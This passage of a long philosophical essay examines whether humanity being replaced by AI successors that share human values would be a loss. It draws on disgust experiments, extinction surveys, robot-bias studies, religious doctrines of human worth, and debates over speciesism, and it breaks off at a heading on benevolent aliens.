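If disgust distorts moral judgement, people who are disgusted by something irrelevant should judge others more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin tested this in 2015 with a meta-analysis of fifty published and unpublished experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers exposed people to a foul smell or a revolting film clip and then asked them to judge somebody's conduct. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, and the estimate fell to −0.01 when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals being more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *People who seem disgusting seem more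 immoral*, a later paper on disgust and morality, therefore treats whether there is any effect as an open question.

Before the correction, the effect was largest when the disgust came from taste or smell. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* cites this as evidence that disgust amplifies condemnation. But in 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated a well-known taste experiment with 1,137 people across eleven samples, where the original had fewer than sixty people. Participants who drank a bitter liquid did not judge more harshly than those who drank water or something sweet.

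Other kinds of discomfort may affect moral judgment as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. In a second experiment, the vomit made people recommend harsher punishments for violations of purity than for other offences, while the ice water had the opposite effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether disgust has any special connection with purity. According to the review *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, they may agree on little more than that people describe some wrongs in the language of disgust and sometimes feel disgusted by them.

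These experiments tested disgust from an irrelevant source, so they don't show what happens when the act itself disgusts people. They do count against the crude debunking claim that people condemn things because of a passing physical reaction. They also fit Midgley's view that the thought often comes with the feeling or before it. That view creates a problem for Kass. If a man feels sick about replacement because he already thinks it would betray his ancestors, his sickness isn't a further reason to oppose it, and his objection depends entirely on whether he is right about the betrayal.

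### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Kass's argument also needs the horror to be widespread. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two American surveys and one Chinese survey in which 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The surveys were small, with 185, 251 and 143 people, but hardly anybody would expect a quarter of people to be neutral about incest or cannibalism.

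Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they judged both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Successors that shared human values could preserve the progress, and the replacement need not cause suffering. The duty to future generations is harder to satisfy, unless the successors count as those generations.

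In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everybody dying. People who choose the second gap judge extinction to be uniquely bad, much worse than the extra deaths alone would make it.

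The main study, whose plan was published before the data were collected, included 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Each participant read one version of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
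| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but survival would lead to an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The version in which people can't have children comes closest to a peaceful replacement, because nobody dies early. In Britain it doubled the share who thought extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that sympathy for the victims usually draws attention away from the loss of the species. In the United States the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. This version still differs from a peaceful replacement, in which people choose to have fewer children, because involuntary sterilisation is a serious wrong in itself.

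The last row of the table shows that people mind extinction much more when it would prevent a wonderful future, but the study didn't test whether they would mind if artificial minds kept our culture and enjoyed that future in our place. The good future in this version was a human one, and the researchers told participants that extinction would also destroy all human knowledge and culture. A successionist therefore can't infer from this result that people mainly care about the wonderful future and would be content for others to have it.

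Recent polls about AI ask mostly about fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 45 per cent were not. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked how dealing with language models would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. A quarter of respondents expected changes mostly for the worse, 9 per cent expected changes mostly for the better, and 41 per cent expected a fairly equal mixture. A person could give any of these answers and still think a peaceful, well-run succession would be either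 fine or monstrous.

### Robots that seem human

Experiments on robots bear more directly on whether people mind non-human minds as such. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six. In the first, which had 204 participants, some saw a photograph of a human, and others saw the same photographs but were told they showed an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, comfort averaged 7.0 with the human and 5.7 with the supposed robot, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. Comfort with real present-day robots averaged 4.3.

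Another experiment, with 301 people, presented the woman in the picture as a pharmacy worker. Participants rated her consciousness and soul at 8.6 on average when they thought she was human and 1.7 when they thought she was a robot, a difference of almost three standard deviations.

To find out why, the researchers recruited another 201 people and told some of them that the robot would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still gave her low scores for consciousness, soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, with an average of 1.7, compared with 7.0 for the human. Those who saw her as less of a living, biological being tended to score her lower on these qualities, and those who scored her lower were less keen on the shop where she worked. De Freitas and colleagues infer that people deny robots a mind because robots aren't biological. That may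 be true, but the experiment changed only the label, "human" or "robot", which has many associations besides biology. The estimate of how much the label affected people's view of the shop, through perceived biology and then perceived mind, was also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 2.33.

The researchers preregistered only the last two of the six experiments, and the difference in shop ratings was smaller in those two. In the fifth, the 610 people in the final sample rated a shop with a human assistant at 6.4 and one with a robot at 5.7, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Two days earlier, they had answered questions such as whether robots will always count for less than humans. The robot put off the 65 per cent who scored higher on this scale but made no significant difference to the others. Letting people think at first that the robot was human didn't make them like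 it any better once they knew.

In the sixth experiment, 519 people read about robots "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally". Some also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines until the radiation killed them. These participants rated the robots less able to understand harm (40 on a 100-point scale, against 47 for people who didn't read about the mines) and less deserving of moral concern (35 against 51). Ratings did not fall in this way for robots that wore out with age. People appear to think less of a mind when using it would otherwise trouble them, as meat-eaters do with animals.

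People readily deny mental traits to robots that act exactly like humans, sometimes for bad reasons, which should worry anyone who trusts their first reaction to artificial minds. But De Freitas and colleagues can't show that preferring humans is a mistake. Their descriptions explain "indistinguishable" mainly in terms of how the robots look, move, talk and work, and a machine might do all that without feeling anything. A participant who thinks that consciousness needs a living body may be wrong, but she isn't being inconsistent. The researchers also didn't address whether somebody who fully accepted the robot's mind could still be right to favour her own kind, as people favour their families. And choosing a pharmacy is a much smaller decision than choosing whether humans or machines should inherit the Earth.

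The fourth experiment tried to change people's beliefs about robot minds. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could have them were more comfortable with a robot serving in a shop (5.1 against 3.9) and more interested in one as a companion (3.5 against 1.9). So part of the aversion seems to come from believing that robots lack conscious minds. But the same people also felt more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines, which is a worry about the boundary itself.

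### Taking the scenario apart

Anyone can examine their own revulsion in a similar way. Suppose Ruth is horrified by an article about AI succession. She may be reacting to killing, to humans losing control, to successors that feel nothing, or to minds that aren't human. To find out, she can start with a scenario that has all four features and remove them one at a time.

1. She removes the killing. Humanity dwindles peacefully and by choice.
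2. She removes the loss of control. People everywhere discuss the change for centuries, nobody manipulates them, and they can reverse it for as long as any of them are alive.
3. She removes the empty minds. The successors are now value-sharing ones.
4. Only the fact that the successors aren't human remains. She asks whether she is still horrified.

The order in which Ruth removes the features may affect the result. Losing control to kind successors might not trouble her, though losing it to empty ones would, so she should also try a different order. She also has to check that she believes each change. The participants who heard that a robot was indistinguishable from a human still attributed almost no soul to it. If Ruth still pictures the successors as cold behind their smiles, she hasn't yet removed the empty minds from the scenario.

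Two comparisons can help explain any revulsion that remains. In the first, humanity dwindles in the same peaceful way, but nothing replaces it. If someone finds this as bad as being replaced by machines, she objects mainly to the end of humanity. In the second, the successors are a gentle species of animal from another planet. If her horror disappears, she was objecting to artificial minds rather than defending human nature.

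If Ruth's horror disappears when she imagines the replacement without the killing or the empty minds, it was a sound response to something terrible, but it gives her no reason to prefer humans to a successor that shares human values. If some of the horror remains after every such change, Kass would say that it still counts as evidence. It does count a little, but people who hated interracial marriage could also have said that their revulsion survived every change they imagined. When they tried to say what was wrong with it, they made false claims about race and the children. Ruth should therefore try to say what would be lost, and check whether her answer is true.

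She might answer, correctly, that nobody would ever again be born to a human mother or remember a human childhood. She may then find that she feels something closer to sorrow than to revulsion, like the sorrow people feel when the last speaker of a language dies. Such sorrow is some evidence that something valuable has been lost, but people can feel it without thinking that anyone did wrong.

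## Do religious accounts give humans a worth that no machine could inherit?

Religious believers often have a definite answer to what the world would lose if humans disappeared. Jews and Christians can say it would lose the creatures God made in his own image. Theologians call this doctrine imago Dei. It comes from two verses in the first chapter of Genesis, where God decides to make humankind in his image and then makes them male and female. Neither verse explains what the image is, and theologians have argued about it ever since. Whether a machine could have the image depends on which interpretation is right.

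The computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld (2002), in *Creating in Our Own Image*, sorted theologians' accounts of the image of God into three groups. Some place the image in a capacity such as reason, some in the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf, and some in relationships with God and other people. She noticed that AI researchers, who wanted to make something in the image of humans, had faced the same choice. Some tried to copy human reasoning, some only wanted machines that did useful jobs, and some wanted machines that could hold a conversation.

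### Reason, stewardship and relationship

For most of Christian history, theologians usually identified the image of God in humans with reason, which Greek philosophers had called the most godlike human faculty. This is the easiest reading for a machine to satisfy. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022) points out that people once thought only humans could recognise faces, summarise texts or play chess, and that engineers have since programmed machines to do all three. A defender of the old view can answer that performing these tasks isn't real reasoning, which requires a mind that understands what it is doing, but the value-sharing successor is assumed to have such a mind.

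The theologian Marius Dorobantu (2022) argues in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this reading had lost most of its supporters before AI threatened it, because biologists kept finding supposedly unique human capacities in other animals. Another objection is that if the image is the power of reason, a man in a coma seems to have less of it than his nurse.

Gerhard von Rad, a German Old Testament scholar, started instead from the Hebrew word for image, which can mean a statue. Ancient kings put up statues of themselves in provinces they couldn't visit, to show who ruled there. Von Rad concluded that God placed humans on earth in the same way, as representatives who uphold his claim to rule it. Herzfeld mentions a statue of a local ruler, found in Syria in 1979, that supports von Rad's reading. Its Aramaic inscription uses two words for the statue that are closely related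 to the Hebrew words for "image" and "likeness" in Genesis.

If being in the image of God is a job, though, others might do it better. Dorobantu asks whether robots that looked after the planet well would be better images of God than we are, and says it wouldn't be hard to improve on our record, given factory farming and the warming climate. Herzfeld associates the fear of being replaced by machines with this reading in particular. She also finds the reading unsatisfying because she has a 93-year-old friend who can now do very little but is still in the image of God.

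A defender can reply that the task depends on appointment, not competence. An ambassador doesn't lose her post because someone cleverer is available, and she has no right to give it to her assistant, however able he is. Only the government that sent her can replace her. If humans are God's representatives, they likewise have no right to hand the earth over to machines on their own authority. This is a real objection to successionism, and it doesn't require the machines to be worse than us in any way. But on this view, human nature matters only because God happened to appoint humans.

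Dorobantu's own reply is that people have misunderstood humanity's job. He follows the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who held that humans have a priestly vocation to raise the whole world to God, so that they can meet him through it. Cleaner rivers and better harvests would not accomplish this, and neither would the future that Ray Kurzweil and other futurists hope for, in which machines fill the universe with intelligence. Dorobantu argues that information isn't spirit, and that spreading it through the cosmos would have no point without God's love. That may be a good answer to Kurzweil, but a conscious successor might want to pray, and Dorobantu doesn't explain why God would not accept its prayers.

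The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth thought the image of God existed in humans' relationship with God and, secondarily, in their relationships with each other, rather than in anything humans are or do. He took the plural in God's words "Let us make humankind" to mean that God is already in relationship within himself, as the Trinity.

Barth set four conditions for a real encounter between two people, and Herzfeld suggests applying them to machines:

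1. Each looks the other in the eye, which means being open and not hiding.
2. They speak to each other and listen, and each understands.
3. They help each other, and each admits to needing help.
4. They do all this gladly, without compulsion.

When Herzfeld was writing, no computer had come close to passing Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in a typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. The researchers had told the model to adopt a persona. Passing the test falls well short of meeting Barth's second condition, because a system can produce convincing replies without understanding anybody. Herzfeld says a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to be a true partner. The value-sharing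 successor is conscious, and if it is also free, it could meet all four conditions.

Dorobantu doubts that any real machine would form deep relationships. He argues that people form them because they are mortal and need one another, whereas an AI with backup copies of itself would risk nothing. He gives the secular argument from vulnerability a theological basis by saying that God accepted suffering and death in Jesus, so humans resemble God most when they are loving and easily hurt. Being more like God therefore doesn't mean being more intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be closer to God than we are, but engineers could make a machine fragile too.

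Dorobantu also expects AI to be too coldly rational to fall in love. That was a natural expectation in 2022, but it fits language models badly, since they learned to write partly from love letters and family quarrels. That doesn't settle whether such a model could love anyone. Dorobantu warns that until we know what makes something a self, "it is not wise to pontificate" that machines will never be selves.

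### God in human flesh

All three readings describe something that another kind of creature could in principle have, but the doctrine of the Incarnation is specifically about humans. Christians believe that God became a human being, Jesus of Nazareth, and the Council of Chalcedon declared in 451 that he was fully human as well as fully God. He had a human mother and got tired and hungry. On the traditional view he is still human. In Luke's Gospel, the risen Jesus shows his friends his hands and feet and eats fish in front of them.

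If God became human, as Christianity teaches, then human flesh matters partly because of its history, as an heirloom does. A machine could be wiser and kinder than any human and still not belong to the species God joined.

Christians also expect God to raise the dead with their bodies, which makes it hard for them to agree with Moravec that a person is a pattern and the rest is jelly. They believe the body belongs to the person for ever, though Paul says God will transform it. This gives embodiment value for its own sake.

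In Christian tradition, angels have minds superior to ours. They are also more powerful than humans, don't age, and, according to most theologians, have no bodies. But Christians did not conclude that humans should make way for them. The Letter to the Hebrews says that Christ came to help Abraham's descendants, not the angels. Someone who believes this has no reason to think a superior mind is entitled to humanity's place.

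Thomas Aquinas makes the argument less secure. In the thirteenth century, he asked why it was fitting for God to take human nature rather than another. He answered that humans can know and love God, and that they needed rescuing from sin. Animals don't meet the first condition, nor angels the second. A conscious machine that could love God and do wrong would seem to meet both. Aquinas meant that God's choice was fitting, not that it was necessary, but neither of his reasons depends on being made of flesh. Theologians have begun to take such cases seriously. *Christian Theological Anthropology and the Challenge of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a digital being could be an object of salvation.

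The worth of human beings is also distinct from the importance of keeping the species going on Earth. In *On the Good of Marriage*, written around 401, Augustine considered the objection to celibacy that if everybody gave up sex, the human race would die out. He answered that he wished everybody would, provided they did it from love and faith, because the City of God would fill up and the world would end sooner. He might not have been horrified by a peaceful dwindling of humanity, but he would have objected to the successionist's motive of making room for something better than people. He would also have denied that the dead had ceased to exist.

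### The Vatican on AI

In January 2025, the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education set out the Catholic Church's view of AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. They argue that "intelligence" means performing tasks when applied to a machine, but in a person it belongs to the whole human being, including the body, and grows through experiences such as an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. They conclude that AI is "a tool, not a person", and say that no AI application can really feel empathy.

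Most of this concerns present systems. The departments say that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, though elsewhere they distinguish people from machines more absolutely. They don't discuss a machine that really was conscious and kind.

The departments write that a person's worth rests on a dignity that comes from being in the image of God, not on skills or achievements, and that it remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an old person who is suffering. This avoids the capacity reading's problem with the man in a coma. It also means that the long comparison between human and artificial intelligence can't settle the question of worth, which depends on whom God made in his image. If a human being who can't think keeps full dignity, then a machine's inability to think isn't what disqualifies it, and gaining that ability wouldn't be enough to qualify it.

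Near the end, the departments warn against ascribing "undue worth" to AI, in a passage that Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reprints. They quote the Book of Wisdom, whose author says that a man is better than the idols he worships, because he has life and they never did. This is a strong argument against worshipping a lifeless object, but it is weaker when applied to a machine with experiences of its own, unless only biological life counts.

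The Vatican returned to the subject in March 2026, when the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise it, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). Pope Leo XIV had approved this study of transhumanism and posthumanism the month before. A notice from the Xaverian missionaries, Saveriani's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), quotes the study's claim that there can be no "trans" or "post" that isn't already included in the newness of Christ.

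Leo then took up the subject in his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). According to LaPresse (2026), the pope uses it to call on people to safeguard a humanity that was revealed fully in Christ and "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour".

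In the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the chapter most relevant to successionism, Leo XIV describes transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives". Posthumanists usually go further than transhumanists and deny that humanity as we know it should remain at the centre, or even continue to exist.

Leo writes that no machine could replace humanity's splendour. Presumably he means that humanity has a worth of its own, which a machine's greater ability could not make up for. He can't mean that machines will never outdo people at anything, since chess programs did so long ago. In the passage LaPresse quotes, he also speaks of an "urgent duty to remain profoundly human", which, like Jonas's duty, would bind even people who had grown tired of being human.

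Like Kass, Leo connects human greatness with human limits, and he pairs them in a heading. A Christian can add that people who needed nothing would have no occasion to receive anything from each other or from God. By itself, this argument would be open to the same reply as the secular versions. But Leo goes on to discuss the doctrine of grace, which is unearned help from God.

He offers self-transcendence through grace as the alternative to self-transcendence through engineering, and one of his headings promises an authentic "more than human". The idea is much older than transhumanism. Dante invented the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happened to him as he rose into Paradise. Aquinas wrote that grace doesn't abolish nature but perfects it, so a saint whom God has transformed is still the same person, not a replacement.

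Leo doesn't reject technology as such. He calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance in another heading, and he closes the chapter with Augustine's contrast between two cities, one built by love of self and one by love of God. If Augustine is right, the same medical program could belong to either city, depending on whether its makers were moved by love of self or love of God.

### Golems, jinn and rebirth

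Evangelical Protestants in the United States reached a similar position more directly. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement of principles on AI. Its signatories affirmed that God gave every human being equal worth by making them in his image, and denied that anyone should assign human worth or moral agency to technology. They said God had entrusted dominion over the earth "solely to humanity". They based these claims on what God gave humans rather than on any ability machines lack, so no advance in AI would refute them.

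Other Protestants have been more open to the idea that machines could share this worth. Anne Foerst, a German Lutheran theologian who worked with the robots Cog and Kismet at MIT, describes the image of God as God's promise to be in relationship with humans. In *God in the Machine* (2004), she argued that a community makes somebody a person by accepting them, and that it might one day accept robots. O'Donovan would resist this because of the contrast he draws between begetting and making.

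Jewish scholars discussed artificial people long before there were computers. The Talmud tells how the sage Rava made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him, got no answer, and told him to return to dust. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, whose family believed that an ancestor had made such a man, or golem, asked whether one could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He saw a case for it, since the Talmud treats a person who raises an orphan as the child's parent and calls the works of the righteous their offspring.

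Ashkenazi decided that it could not, reasoning that Rabbi Zeira would hardly have destroyed the creature if it had been fit for such a use. Destroying it wasn't murder either, because Ashkenazi read the ban on bloodshed in Genesis 9 as protecting a human being who had formed inside another human being. The same verse gives the image of God as the reason not to kill, so his reading bears directly on AI. It ties legal protection to the womb, which excludes machines. But taken strictly it would also exclude a baby from an artificial womb, and few rabbis would want to say that killing one was permissible. Another commentator, Samuel Eidels, explained the golem's silence by saying that Rava couldn't give it the power of speech, which comes from the soul, so a golem that talked would have been a much harder case for him.

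The Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, compares God with a king who mints coins. The king's coins are all stamped with one seal and come out alike, whereas God stamps every person with the seal of Adam and no two are the same. The rabbis conclude that whoever destroys one life destroys a whole world. This directly contradicts the idea that a person is a carrier of value whom a better one could replace. Copies of a program are all alike, as the king's coins are, so the comparison also separates people from software, though not from a mind that nobody could copy.

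In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on the earth, a word that modern Muslims usually translate as trustee or deputy. The angels object that humans will shed blood. Elsewhere God offers a Trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and humans accept it. Many commentators understand the Trust as moral responsibility. The Qur'an also describes the *fitra*, the nature on which God created people, and adds that there is no altering God's creation. Muslims commonly take the *fitra* to include an inclination towards God that every child is born with. An AI's inclinations, by contrast, come from its training, and its developers can change them.

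Yet Muslims believe that humans share moral responsibility with the jinn, invisible beings whom God made from fire and who can also believe, disobey and face judgement. So Islam doesn't limit moral standing to creatures of flesh. Some early commentators took *khalifa* to mean "successor", because they held that jinn had lived on the earth before Adam and lost it through their violence. On their reading, God has already replaced one kind of mind with another. But God made that change, as a judgement, and the story doesn't justify humans giving up their place to a more intelligent successor.

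Buddhists tend to give less weight to species, since they believe that one stream of consciousness can pass through human, animal and divine lives. They still prize human birth, and in one early discourse the Buddha compares its rarity to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once in a hundred years, will put its neck through a yoke drifting on the ocean. But they usually value it instrumentally, as an opportunity for release. Humans suffer enough to want release and have enough sense to seek it, while the gods are too comfortable to try.

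The Dalai Lama told a group of scientists in the 1980s that he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer, if a computer ever became able to support one. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori went further in *The Buddha in the Robot*, writing that robots have the potential for buddhahood. A Buddhist who agreed with them would owe an AI successor that shared human values the same compassion as any other being that can suffer. She could still object to humans being replaced if the successors' lives were so pleasant that they never sought liberation.

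### Christians who want to go further

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that evolution had a direction. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described how matter had given rise to life and life to thought. He predicted that human minds would gradually converge on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Julian Huxley, an early champion of transhumanism, wrote the introduction to the English translation. In 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics about serious errors in Teilhard's books, though Pope Francis later cited him with approval.

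Teilhard held that real union makes the members of a group more distinct, as a good marriage can make two people more themselves. He would have seen a future without human persons as a failure of evolution, though people sometimes take him for a prophet of machine succession.

Organised religious transhumanists hold similar hopes. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, draw on the Latter-day Saint teaching that humans can become like God. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association believe that God means to renew creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to join in by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. They have a fair point against bioconservatives, because Jesus healed the sick and raised Lazarus, and never told anyone to accept a limit for their own good. Both groups want people to be transformed and to survive the change,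 so they disagree with Leo about means and give very little support to successionists.

### Could God give machines the same worth?

A believer who says that no machine could have human worth seems to be setting limits on God's power. According to Genesis, God made Adam out of dust, so the material was no obstacle. John the Baptist told people who were proud of their ancestry that God could raise up children for Abraham out of stones. Turing used this argument about God's power in the 1950 paper in which he proposed his test. In reply to the theological objection, he wrote that people who built thinking machines would no more be usurping God's power to create souls than parents are when they have children. Both, he wrote, would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

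Turing said he wasn't much impressed by theological arguments, but this one is sound against anyone who believes God is free. The usual reply is that God's ability to do something isn't evidence that he has done it. Christians and Jews read in scripture that God gave his image to humans, and they find nothing comparable there about computers. A believer can therefore presume that a machine lacks God's image unless there is evidence otherwise. But the presumption could be wrong, and the mistake would be serious if it led people to mistreat a creature that God loved.

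Even if a machine could have a soul, that would not show that it should replace humans. When a couple have a second child, they can love the new baby without loving the first child any less, and the baby doesn't take her brother's place. Similarly, if God gave his image to machines as well, humans would have strong reasons to treat the machines justly but no new reason to disappear. People who believe humans are made in God's image can therefore grant AIs moral standing and still reject the successionist claim that nothing is lost when a better carrier of worth replaces a worse one.

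### Premises that only believers accept

These arguments will not persuade an atheist, and the ones that tie worth most firmly to the human body are the hardest for nonbelievers to accept. Someone can agree with Dorobantu about vulnerability and love without believing in God, but a suitable machine might have both, and only a Christian can appeal to the Incarnation. Religious arguments therefore seem a poor basis for laws that bind people of every faith and none. Harrington finds the same difficulty even among political allies, since American conservatives who believe in a fixed human nature share a coalition with others who are happy to pursue artificial general intelligence and re-engineer the body.

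Believers reply that secular accounts of human dignity are no better justified. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights asserts, without proving it, that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity. Nobody has derived equal worth from biology, and people are plainly unequal in reason, kindness and most other traits that might explain equal worth. The successionist's first premise, that only experience, welfare and good values matter for their own sake, is no easier to prove.

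This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses religious premises merely because they are unproven. But some unproven premises are much more widely shared than others. Nearly everybody, including people who reject every religion, accepts that agony is bad, while most people don't believe that God became a man in Galilee. A Christian can reasonably believe this and still have no answer for a Buddhist who asks why it should determine what she may build.

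The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions that preceded the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, often described how people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. One of them explained that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. This worked because their different reasons all supported rights for the same human beings. But those reasons lead to different answers about machines. A person who thinks dignity comes from consciousness will extend it to a conscious machine, and one who thinks it comes from God's choice of human flesh may not, so they can no longer avoid discussing their reasons.

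## Is preferring humans to AI that shares our values a form of speciesism?

People who think dignity comes from consciousness may suspect that anyone who reserves it for humans is prejudiced. The philosopher Peter Singer made this charge famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which is about animals, not machines. He starts from a principle that most people already use to condemn racism, that a difference between two beings justifies treating them differently only if it is relevant to the treatment. A doctor may give penicillin to one patient and not to another because only one has an infection, but not because only one is white. Singer thinks species is like race in this respect, so if a pig and a person feel equal pain, their pain should count equally.

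Singer thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that is aware of itself and has plans for its future, so he doesn't conclude that all lives are equally valuable. This gives him a reason to rescue a woman before a mouse that doesn't depend on her species. But an AI successor that shared our values would have plans too. On Singer's principle, a rescuer who still chose the woman over the successor because she was human would be like one who chose her because she was white.

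The charge of speciesism is harder to apply to beings that don't exist yet. People who refuse to build a successor don't give its interests too little weight, because it has no interests until somebody builds it. They might still have a bad motive. A couple who would rather have no grandchildren than mixed-race ones are prejudiced, though they harm no existing grandchild. So the charge has to cover why people prefer a human future as well as how they would treat the machines.

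### Page, Musk and the case for delaying AI

In April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified about a quarrel with Larry Page. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk said he told Page that was insane, and Page called him a speciesist. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* gives the phrase as "a speciesist for being pro-human".

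This is Musk's account, which he gave to support his claim that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to counter Google. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost the case in May. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* relays Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which dates the quarrel to 2013 instead of 2015. Business Insider (2023), relaying The New York Times, adds that Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually. He could have expected that without being content for machines to kill people, so it is hard to be sure what he believed.

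If Musk's account is accurate, Page misused the word "speciesist". Singer's principle requires us to count the interests of the people whom AI would wipe out, and those people can object to being killed without being prejudiced against AI.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, makes the charge more carefully. He addresses effective altruists who want to delay advanced AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and those who favour delay usually argue that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. Barnett agrees that this is a good argument for stopping an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind. But he thinks AIs that took over could build their own civilisation, and their lives might be as good as ours. An impartial utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible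 no matter whose it is, would then have no built-in reason to prefer the human future. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species.

He accepts that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time to die. But he thinks their interests may favour developing AI quickly, because advanced AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. He expects they would want a delay if they thought AI was more likely than not to cause extinction, but not if they put the risk below about 15 per cent.

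Barnett is right that human extinction and the loss of everything valuable are different things. But many of the people he criticises fear AIs that feel nothing, or that want something worthless, and these fears have nothing to do with species. He replies that they rarely offer evidence, and that AIs could just as easily have better values than ours. Even if the uncertainty is as evenly balanced as he says, that isn't a reason to be indifferent. If we wait, we can still build successors later, but we can't undo extinction. Waiting has drawbacks, as Barnett says, but someone with no special attachment to humans could still favour it. His charge of speciesism applies only to people who would still object if the successors were conscious and shared our values.

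### "More important to us"

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, argues that people need not apologise for putting humans first.

Williams begins with the old idea that humans have a definite importance in the universe. He rejects it because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anyone could measure that importance. Renaissance writers on human dignity thought humans were splendidly important, while Luther thought they were wretched but that their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Bertrand Russell wrote about the tiny earth and the pitiless expanses of space as though the universe had judged humans insignificant. In Williams's view, the universe has no standards, so humans can neither be important to it nor fall short.

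Williams argues that people who put humans first need only believe that humans are "more important to us". Critics often suppose that they must believe humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms. It is unsurprising that humans are more important to us, since everyone discussing the question is human.

The critics may then say that this preference still needs a reason, and that "she's one of us" is no better than "she's white". Williams answers that the two work differently. Few racists ever thought that skin colour alone was a reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But firefighters who hear that there are human beings in a burning building go in without asking how intelligent those people are. "It's a human being" seems to be a reason even without a theory about what makes humans special.

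Singer would replace "human being" with a list of properties, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties count as reasons if being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, because we also value human beings. If they count because it is simply better for the universe to contain self-aware beings, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view. A bioconservative can ask the same question of a successionist who says that only consciousness, welfare and good values matter.

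Many utilitarians answer by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. They think we would be less biased if we acted as he would want. Williams asks what it would be like to take on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds. He thinks it would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would want to destroy the planet. In his view, we have to care more about some suffering than other suffering to stay sane.

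### The benevolent aliens

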